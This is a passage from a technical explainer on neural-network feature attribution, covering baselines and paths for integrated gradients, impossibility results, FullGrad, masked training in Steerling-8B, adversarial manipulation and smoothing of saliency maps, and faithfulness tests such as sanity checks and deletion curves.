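Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. They add that this is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can give a photograph of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions that use this photograph as the baseline could reflect the disturbance. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but they prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly.

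With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel receives no attribution no matter how much the network depends on it being black. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, samples from the training data, a blurred copy of the image, and a paraphrase of a sentence. Each baseline measures the effect of a different change to the input, so published attributions need to specify which one was used.

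### The path and the inputs on it

Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends on the path from the baseline to the input. In the minimum example, if we raise x₁ from 0 to 1 and then x₂ from 0 to 3, the output stays at 0 during the first step and rises to 1 during the second, so x₂ gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives it all to x₁. The Shapley value, the game theory concept behind SHAP, averages over every order and gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between this answer and their own is "somewhat subjective".

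The argument for integrating the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input comes from economic research on how to divide a project's cost among its participants. It starts with four requirements. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The second requirement is that a feature the network ignores must score zero. Linearity requires that, if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. Only methods that integrate the gradient along a path, and averages of such methods, meet all four requirements. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal attributions to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal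 values in both the input and the baseline.

The Shapley value also treats interchangeable features equally, so integrated gradients is not the only method that meets the requirements once averages of paths are allowed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) looks for sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. With such a set, users would know exactly what they accept by choosing the method, but they would still have to decide whether the axioms suit their question.

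Implementation invariance is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only networks that agree on the output being explained. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it changes both the plain gradient and the integrated gradients of a logit.

Many points on the path may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In the fireboat example, nearly all of the rise in probability happened below a fifth of normal brightness, so the attributions came mostly from the network's slopes on very dark images. Such images are probably rare among its training photographs, so training had constrained those slopes least. The maps still looked sensible, with the boat and its spray of water standing out at low brightness.

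The problem is worse for text. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for each word, and acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. That argument applies only to the zero vector itself, not to the points between it and the real word. A vector three-tenths of the way from zero to "morning" generally isn't the vector of any word, yet the method gives the network's slope there as much weight as its slope at the real word. Sarpong and Commey mention paths designed to avoid such points, including one that gradually sharpens a blurred image and one that uses a generative model to supply the intermediate inputs.

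### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that two desirable properties of saliency maps are, in general, incompatible for piecewise-linear functions. These functions, which include those computed by ReLU networks, have the form w·x + b on each piece.

Weak dependence requires the map to be constant within a piece and to depend only on that piece's w and b. The plain gradient satisfies this because it equals w throughout the piece. In this theorem, completeness means that the map and the input together determine the output f(x). In a version with a baseline, the two inputs and their maps determine f(x) − f(x′). This condition is looser than requiring attributions to add up to the change in output, so the impossibility result also covers methods such as integrated gradients.

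The proof compares the D entries of a saliency map, one per input feature, with the D + 1 parameters of a linear piece, which are the D weights in w and the constant b. Under weak dependence, some pieces with different parameters must therefore have the same map. But these pieces give different outputs somewhere nearby, so the map can't determine the output. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient is 0 above x = 1, as it would be for a network that always returned 0, so knowing the gradient and x does not tell us whether the output is 1 or 0.

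The counting step assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights, which Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. Without this assumption, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits and recover both later. No one would want to use such a map to interpret a network, so the omission matters little in practice.

Srinivas and Fleuret exempt ReLU networks without bias terms from their result, because f(x) = ∇f · x holds exactly for these networks and the gradient has both properties. In the baseline version, they also exempt linear models and inputs that lie on the same linear piece as the baseline. Where the result does apply, a method can still satisfy either property alone.

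Srinivas and Fleuret show what giving up weak dependence means with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). They find this change in ranking counter-intuitive because the slopes are (3, 1) at both points, so the output is more sensitive to x₁ in both cases.

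Their function is 0 whenever only one feature exceeds 1, so it is discontinuous and no ReLU network could compute it. But the continuous function 2x₁ + 3 min(x₂, 1) shows the same reversal. Its attributions are (2.4, 3) at (1.2, 1.2) and (8, 3) at (4, 4), while its slopes are (2, 0) at both points. Each attribution is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to 0, so the reversal correctly describes the effect of removal. It looks wrong only as a description of the effect of a small change. The theorem is best understood as showing that one map with D numbers can't measure both effects.

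### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret's way round the theorem is to report more than D numbers. If someone multiplies all the inputs and biases of a ReLU network by the same positive number k, the output is also multiplied by k. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the bⱼ are the biases. The input gradient and the bias terms bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ together form the network's "full-gradients". They stay constant within a linear piece and, together with the input, determine the output exactly, without any baseline. Other kinds of network need extra terms for whatever the slopes fail to account for. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the implicit biases from normalisation layers were often much larger than the explicit ones.

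To apply this to the one-ReLU example, we can write it as f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2, the input term is 0, the term for a is 1 and the term for b is 0. At x = 0.5, the same terms are 0.5, 1 and −1, which add up to the output of 0.5.

This accounts for the output, but at x = 2 it gives all the credit to the constant a and does not show that lowering x to 0 would lower the output. Full-gradients also lack implementation invariance, meaning that they can differ between networks that compute the same function. The formula x − ReLU(x − 1) equals the original function for every x, but at x = 2 its full-gradients credit the bias inside the ReLU rather than a constant outside it. This may be acceptable to someone studying a particular network's parts.

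For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single map, FullGrad. They take absolute values of gradient times input and of the bias terms in each convolutional layer, rescale them, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them up. FullGrad did better than integrated gradients and the other methods they compared it with on two deletion tests, which check what happens when pixels are replaced. But it still has only one number per pixel, so it can't satisfy both properties, as they acknowledge. How well it does also depends on how the terms are processed. A version that kept the signs did better on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worse on the two deletion tests.

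### What complete and linear attributions leave undetermined

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on what someone can infer from the scores of complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

The one-ReLU function, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, can again serve as an illustration. Compare it with two other functions:

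- g(x) = x/2
- k(x) = 3x up to x = 1, then 5 − 2x

All three functions return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in every case. But near x = 2, the original function is flat, g rises and k falls. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether a slight increase in x would raise the output. If they answer "yes" with probability q whenever the attribution is 1, they will be right about g with probability q and right about k with probability 1 − q. These probabilities average 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

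The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near an input. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when one hypothesis holds, plus its worst-case chance of being right when the other holds, cannot exceed 1. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that bend between the baseline and the input, as k does, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the hypotheses concern a limited region around the input, so that models can differ there and compensate elsewhere to keep the attributions the same.

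A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. A positive attribution for income is not enough to tell, because it compares the applicant's income with the baseline, and the model might respond quite differently to an increase from the current level.

Several options remain despite the theorem. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right answer. Linear models have constant slopes between the baseline and the input, so their attributions reveal those slopes. People can also query the model directly. Running the three functions at x = 2.1 gives 1, 1.05 and 0.8, which answers the question. This takes more queries when there are many features or a wide range of possible changes, but it gives the user evidence about the question they asked.

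Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions perform at chance on the networks people train. It also doesn't rule out every use of attributions. In the example, an attribution of 1 correctly describes what happens when x goes to 0, for all three functions. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proving that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. That description fits Srinivas and Fleuret's result better. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these properties don't guarantee useful information about local behaviour.

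### Training a model to handle missing words

Off-distribution baselines cause difficulties because people choose how to represent absence after training the network. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, the language model from August 2026 with a layer of labelled concepts, instead learns a representation of absence during training. The training program replaces random tokens with a mask marker, and the model learns to restore them. The program draws a new masking rate for each block of text, so the examples range from nearly intact to almost entirely masked.

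Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token, and require two things. Agreement means that the attributions predict the effect of each intervention on the logit to within a tolerance ξ:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the change observed after running the model on the altered input, and Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the attributions alone. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient predicts no change when x goes from 2 to 0, but the output falls by 1, so the two values disagree at any tolerance below 1.

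A way of removing a feature is valid if training covered the altered inputs it produces. Replacing a word with a vector of zeros and measuring the output directly leaves no prediction error, but the result may only show how the model reacts to an input it was never trained to handle. Masking a word in Steerling-8B is valid because the model was trained on masked inputs.

Masking a feature still measures only one kind of removal, even when the model was trained with masks. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature with a reference value and averaging the output over the feature's likely values given the other features. Suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ and the model computes 4x₁. At the input (1, 2), replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 4. Averaging leaves the output unchanged, because x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 2. Masked training pushes a model towards the second kind of removal,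 since the model learns to infer missing words from context. Masking "France" in a passage that also mentions Paris might hardly change the output, even if the model uses the word "France" when it is there.

Madsen and colleagues compute input attributions using integrated gradients from the mask's vector to the token's vector, rather than by masking each token and measuring the difference. Training masked whole tokens, so the model saw only the two ends of the line between these vectors, although the paper describes the line as a path of states that the model was trained on. Training therefore does not make the intermediate points, where the method takes its gradients, valid inputs.

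How much this matters depends on how the method treats the other tokens. If they stay fixed while one token moves, completeness makes that token's attribution equal to the effect of masking it, apart from numerical error. Running the model once with the token and once without it would give the same number and avoid the untrained points. If all the tokens move together, the attributions add up to the effect of masking everything, but an individual attribution can differ from the effect of masking that token alone, as in the minimum example. Training the model with masks makes masking a valid intervention, but does not by itself make the attributions match the effects of masking.

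The main interpretability results for Steerling-8B concern concepts. Madsen and colleagues track four measures as their models grow: how accurately the model detects concepts, how independent the labelled concepts are of the rest, how much of each logit the concepts account for, and whether they point to related words. None of these measures tests whether a token's attribution matches the effect of masking it, so good results on them are weak evidence of a match.

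It is also uncertain how much the trained mask reduces performance. Steerling-8B performs about 10% worse than similar models, but this gap combines the effects of less computation, different data, the concept layer and the masked objective. Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's small overhead by training smaller models with and without it, for both next-token prediction and masked training. These comparisons don't measure the effect of switching from next-token prediction to masking, the change that provides the trained baseline. Nor can this effect be determined from the reported losses, because they are exact for next-token models but estimates of an upper bound for masked models.

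## Small input changes can alter the attribution map

Two inputs that look identical to a person can have quite different gradients, even if the network gives both the same output. If a doctor used a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy, a little noise in the scan could change the biopsy site without changing the network's diagnosis.

Suppose a network returns the larger of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which it can compute with one ReLU as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Changing each input by 0.01 moves all the attribution from x₁ to x₂.

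A standard measure of this instability is max-sensitivity, which comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It is the largest change in an attribution φ that any input change of length r or less can cause:

SENS_max(φ, f, x, r) = max ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The point (1, 0.99) is about 0.007 from the border between the two linear pieces, so the max-sensitivity of the gradient there is 0 for any r below that distance and 1.41 for any larger r.

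### Curvature and the size of the step

When the input of a smooth network changes by a small step δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For example, f = x₁ + 50x₂² has gradient (1, 0) at the origin. Raising x₂ to 0.01 raises the output by only 0.005 but changes the gradient to (1, 1), because the second component grows by the curvature, 100, times the step, 0.01. The output changes so little because its slope in the x₂ direction starts at zero, so the change is proportional to the square of the step.

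Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a bound. The total change in the gradient between two inputs is the integral of the Hessian along any path between them. If the size of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H\*, then

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ H\* · L

where L is the length of the path. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable map, while high curvature only makes an unstable one possible.

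In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear piece but undefined at the borders, where the slope jumps, so no finite H\* exists. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a separate bound for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights, which suggests that training with smaller weights should make the attribution map more stable.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, argue that attribution maps are more fragile when images have more pixels. Suppose a unit's weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over d inputs. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the unit's weighted sum by ε√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the sum moves by about 388ε, and an invisible change to each pixel can push the unit into a region with a different slope. The map changes shape when several units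 respond differently, because with only one unit the gradient for every input would be scaled by the same factor and a normalised map would look the same.

### The first attacks on attribution maps

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They limited how far each pixel value could change and required the predicted label to stay the same. One attack lowered the attribution scores of the most important pixels, another moved the attribution map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. The attacks need second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the researchers designed each attack on a smooth approximation of the network and then tested the altered image on the original network.

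When each pixel value could change by at most 8 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the map for a photograph of a trailer truck moved to a cloud above the truck. Even when 8 was randomly added to or subtracted from each value, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

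The overlap figure overstates the effect of random noise, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image and the overall shape of the maps changed little. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The smaller CIFAR-10 images were more resistant than the ImageNet ones, as expected from the argument about the number of pixels.

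Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire map. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, g is the network's vector of outputs, and γ sets how strongly to penalise changes in the output. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that the map VGG-16 produced for each one resembled the map of another photograph. A picture of a dog acquired the map of a cat, and one map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Every label stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other architectures. These attacks alter only the image, whereas Anders and colleagues altered the network.

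### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing each ReLU with a softplus function when computing the map:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

The slope of softplus is s = 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Its second derivative is βs(1 − s). Since s(1 − s) is at most ¼, the curvature is at most β/4, reached at x = 0. A large β makes the function almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β makes it smoother.

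With β = 10, the gradient of the smoothed max function is (0.525, 0.475) at (1, 0.99) and (0.475, 0.525) at (0.99, 1). Smoothing reduces the distance between the two gradients from 1.41 to 0.07. The smoothed function's Hessian has a size of at most 5 and the points are 0.014 apart, so the curvature bound limits this distance to 5 × 0.014 = 0.07, almost exactly the distance observed.

On manipulated images, lowering β largely restored the original maps. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly and found them considerably harder, but not impossible, to manipulate.

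SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, leaves the network alone and averages its gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, M(x) estimates the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at x is the average of f over noisy versions of x. In the max example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a gradient of about (0.528, 0.472) at (1, 0.99), nearly the same as with softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and softplus agree exactly for a single ReLU unit and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. For deep networks, they observed only that the maps look similar. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes, one for each noisy copy, while softplus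 needs one.

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what the correct map is. They base their case for averaging on an example in which they gradually changed an image by an imperceptible amount. The slopes for one pixel fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image along the way correctly.

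Some of SmoothGrad's samples are not valid images, because adding noise to a black pixel gives a value below black about half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise left in the maps to these out-of-range samples, and estimates the proportion of such noise at up to 12.6%.

Grad-CAM gets smoother maps by working at a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer contains several channels, each a coarse grid of activations Aₖ(i, j). The method averages the slope of the class score over the positions in each channel to get a weight αₖ, then computes

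M(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a standard ResNet50, the grid for a 224-by-224 image is only 7 by 7, so the map can show roughly where the evidence is but not which pixels matter.

### What a smoothed map explains

At (1, 0.99), the softplus gradient gives x₂ almost half the credit, although raising or lowering x₂ by 0.005 has no effect on the original function. The smoothed surrogate's outputs also differ from the original's. With β = 10, it returns 1.064 at this point instead of 1.

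The surrogate can still be a better guide to larger changes. Suppose we raise or lower each input by 0.1, one at a time. The original gradient predicts two of the four effects exactly but misses the other two by 0.09, for a mean squared error of 0.0041. The smoothed gradient predicts none exactly, but its mean squared error is 0.0020. This average error over a stated set of changes is called infidelity. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves that smoothing lowers sensitivity and, under certain conditions, infidelity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the conflict is between accuracy at a point and average accuracy around it.

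Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure how far a surrogate departs from the network. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the two functions, summed over the data. Most attribution methods never write their surrogate down, so the gap is hard to compute directly. As a substitute, they measure how grainy each map is. They split the map into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to pixel-sized speckles, and compute the average frequency, weighted by the power S(ω) at each frequency ω:

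EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

The estimated gap is the absolute difference between a method's EF and the plain gradient's. The table gives the paper's results, in its scaled units, for two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One network used ReLUs, and the other used softplus with β = 0.9 from the start of training.

| Method | ReLU: EF | ReLU: gap | Softplus: EF | Softplus: gap |
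|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and it had no gap because it came from the network itself. Among pretrained ImageNet models, Grad-CAM had the largest gap, at 0.130 for ResNet50 and 0.041 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. SmoothGrad's gaps were 0.017 and 0.001.

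These results support training smoother networks, but the gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. EF does not change when a map is shifted or rotated, so a map that highlighted the wrong corner of the image could have a gap of zero. The gap also takes the plain gradient as the standard of faithfulness, which suits questions about tiny changes but not questions about removing a feature. That may be why integrated gradients scores so well here despite measuring something different from the gradient. Training a smoother network also does not help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

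### Training networks with lower curvature

To lower curvature during training, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the weights small with weight decay, used softplus units, and penalized the Hessian directly. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They instead drew a random vector v and differentiated v · ∇f, which gives Hv. The average squared length of Hv equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian, and each sample needs only two backward passes.

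They then compared the maps of CIFAR-10 images before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. For plain gradients, the correlation between the two maps was 0.32 in an ordinary network and 0.73 in the smoother one. For integrated gradients, it was 0.53 and 0.82. Because the noise was random, these correlations do not measure how well the network would resist a deliberate attack.

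Other penalties target only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares several such methods and proposes one that aims to keep feature rankings stable.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, also affects the maps. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the maps of robust networks show more of the image's structure. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* found that adversarial training made gradients less sensitive and more faithful. Adversarial training and curvature penalties both slow training.

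*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, which is to train with a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable. For example, gradient descent on the loss ½aw², where w is a weight and a is the curvature, replaces w with (1 − ηa)w at each step, where η is the learning rate. The weight shrinks towards the minimum only if a is below 2/η. A high learning rate therefore prevents training from settling where the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights.

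Attribution depends on the inputs, so the argument needs a link between the two. For a unit that computes z = wx, the slope with respect to w is x and the slope with respect to x is w. Hence

(x²/w²) · (∂z/∂x)² = (∂z/∂w)²

and a limit on the slope for the weight also limits the slope for the input, provided that the factor x²/w² doesn't shrink. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a similar inequality for whole networks. They assume that training has nearly converged and that the corresponding factor does not fall as the learning rate rises. The argument lowers a ceiling on input curvature, which doesn't guarantee that the curvature itself falls, so the case rests mainly on the experiments.

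Researchers trained ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette and searched for small input changes that rotated the gradient map as far as possible. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
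| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The high learning rate matched the gradient-length penalty with about a quarter of the computation. The improvement was large for ResNet50 but modest for ViT-B/16, whose maps were already stable. The transformer also needed a learning rate ten times lower in its final layer to keep training stable. The high learning rate raised accuracy by six percentage points in both networks, so the ordinary setting was probably too low. A network whose learning rate was already tuned might gain less.

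The last row of the table shows how badly a surrogate can misrepresent a network. Replacing the ReLUs in the trained ResNet50 with softplus produced perfectly stable maps, but they explain a function that can no longer classify images. Accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet18's plain gradients from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. The sensitivity of integrated gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.14. On STL10, which has few labelled images, a small transformer's sensitivity fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test pretrained transformers or training on the full ImageNet dataset. They caution that the link may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which developers normally use to train large language models.

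The method often fails for maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how much each position draws on the others. Softmax makes these weights sum to 1, and Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that their stability depends on how evenly they are spread rather than on curvature. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised alternative restored the method's benefit, but only with some activation functions, and developers who make this change cannot reuse pretrained weights.

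### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues say that the maps differ because the network is fragile. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, so they do not think their attacks show that saliency methods are broken. Smilkov and colleagues suspect instead that much of the fluctuation is meaningless, though they accept that a network might really rely on scattered pixels.

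Both views can be right about the same network, depending on the size of the change being explained. In the max example, lowering x₁ by 0.005 lowers the output by 0.005 at (1, 0.99) and has no effect at (0.99, 1), so the two gradients correctly reflect a real difference. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 0.01 at the first point and has no effect at the second. It would therefore be a mistake to use the gradients to judge the effect of removing x₁, because they would suggest a large difference between the two points when there is almost none.

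In other networks, a tiny change in the input really changes which features matter. Suppose a network returns x₁ when a third input s is below 0.5 and x₂ when s is above it. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, moving s from 0.49 to 0.51 leaves the output at 1. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1 when s is 0.49 and has no effect when s is 0.51, so a faithful map has to change abruptly between those values. Averaging the map over a wide range of s would give x₁ and x₂ about half the credit each, which is wrong on both sides of the threshold.

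People can check whether the map is unreliable or the network is unstable by making the change they care about at both inputs and running the network. If the effects are similar but the maps differ, the map is a poor guide to that change and smoothing may improve it. If the effects differ too, the network is unstable and smoothing would hide the instability. For detecting attacks, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, want maps to ignore small changes that leave the decision alone but to react strongly when an imperceptible change alters it. Heavy smoothing could suppress the map's response to both kinds of change.

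## How faithfulness is tested and where the tests fail

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test maps indirectly. Some tests damage the network and check whether the map changes. Others change the input and check whether the output responds as the map predicts. Any of these tests can fail a good map or pass a bad one, and later work has overturned some of the early results.

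### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that a saliency method should pass before anyone relies on its maps. For the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't show what the network learned.

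The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized several layers of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar. But the signs had changed, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

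Convolutional networks can pick out edges without any training, which explains part of this. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the saliency map. An edge detector that uses no network also produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

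Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't alter the backward pass did respond to random weights, but cautioned that results depend on how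 the weights are randomised.

Passing both tests shows very little about whether a method is faithful. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would give every network a different map and so pass both tests. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, although the two-object experiments suggest that a method can also fail because of the images used to test it.

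Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, applied another version of the weight test to networks that plan delivery routes. In trained networks with an attention-based encoder, perturbing the customer with the highest attribution changed the next stop 47% of the time, compared with 27% in copies with random weights. With a graph-based encoder, the figures were 49% and 12%. Afifi concludes that part of the attention-based networks' saliency comes from their architecture. The figures don't establish this, because some random networks may change their choices easily no matter which customer is perturbed. Perturbing a randomly chosen customer as well would show how much the attribution contributed.

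### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, researchers remove features in order of attribution, highest first, and record the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the score. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under its output curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

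Two common scores for text use a cut-off instead of a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only those words remain, and it should be small.

Suppose a network classifies a review as positive if it contains "superb" or "thrilling", and one review contains both. An attribution that selects only "superb" gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that word alone is enough for a positive classification. It gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because "thrilling" still produces the same classification when "superb" is removed. If the network required both words, the two scores would be reversed.

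The scores also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement. A test that paints pixels black may be biased towards integrated gradients with a black baseline, because both treat black as the absence of a feature. The test would therefore not reveal that the method gives black pixels no attribution even when they matter to the prediction.

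Deletion usually creates off-distribution inputs, since few training photographs contain grey squares. In the earlier two-feature example, where x₂ is always twice x₁, the functions 4x₁ and 6x₁ − x₂ agree on all the data. But at (1, 2), setting x₂ to 0 leaves the first at 4 and raises the second from 4 to 6. The deletion test correctly measures each network's response to (1, 0), but the training data did not determine that response. An image classifier's score might fall because the evidence for the class has gone or because the grey square itself disrupts the network's output.

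Scoring a deletion test on logits adds another problem. If we read the logits as an implicit density model, Srinivas and Fleuret point out, the change in a logit when deletion turns the image x into x′ is the logarithm of a density ratio:

zᵢ(x′) − zᵢ(x) = log [p(x′ | y = i) / p(x | y = i)]

The test then compares how typical of class i the altered and original images are, according to a density that classification training does not constrain. For example, suppose the logits of two classes are 4 and 1 before deletion and −1 and −4 afterwards. The probability of the first class stays at 0.95, but its logit falls by 5, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the network needed the deleted pixels.

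Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring the test on probabilities or classification accuracy instead, but probabilities can hide real changes when the network is very confident. If the logits for two classes are 12 and 0 and deletion halves the first, that class's probability falls only from 0.999994 to 0.998. Using the difference between logits avoids both problems.

### Removing features and retraining

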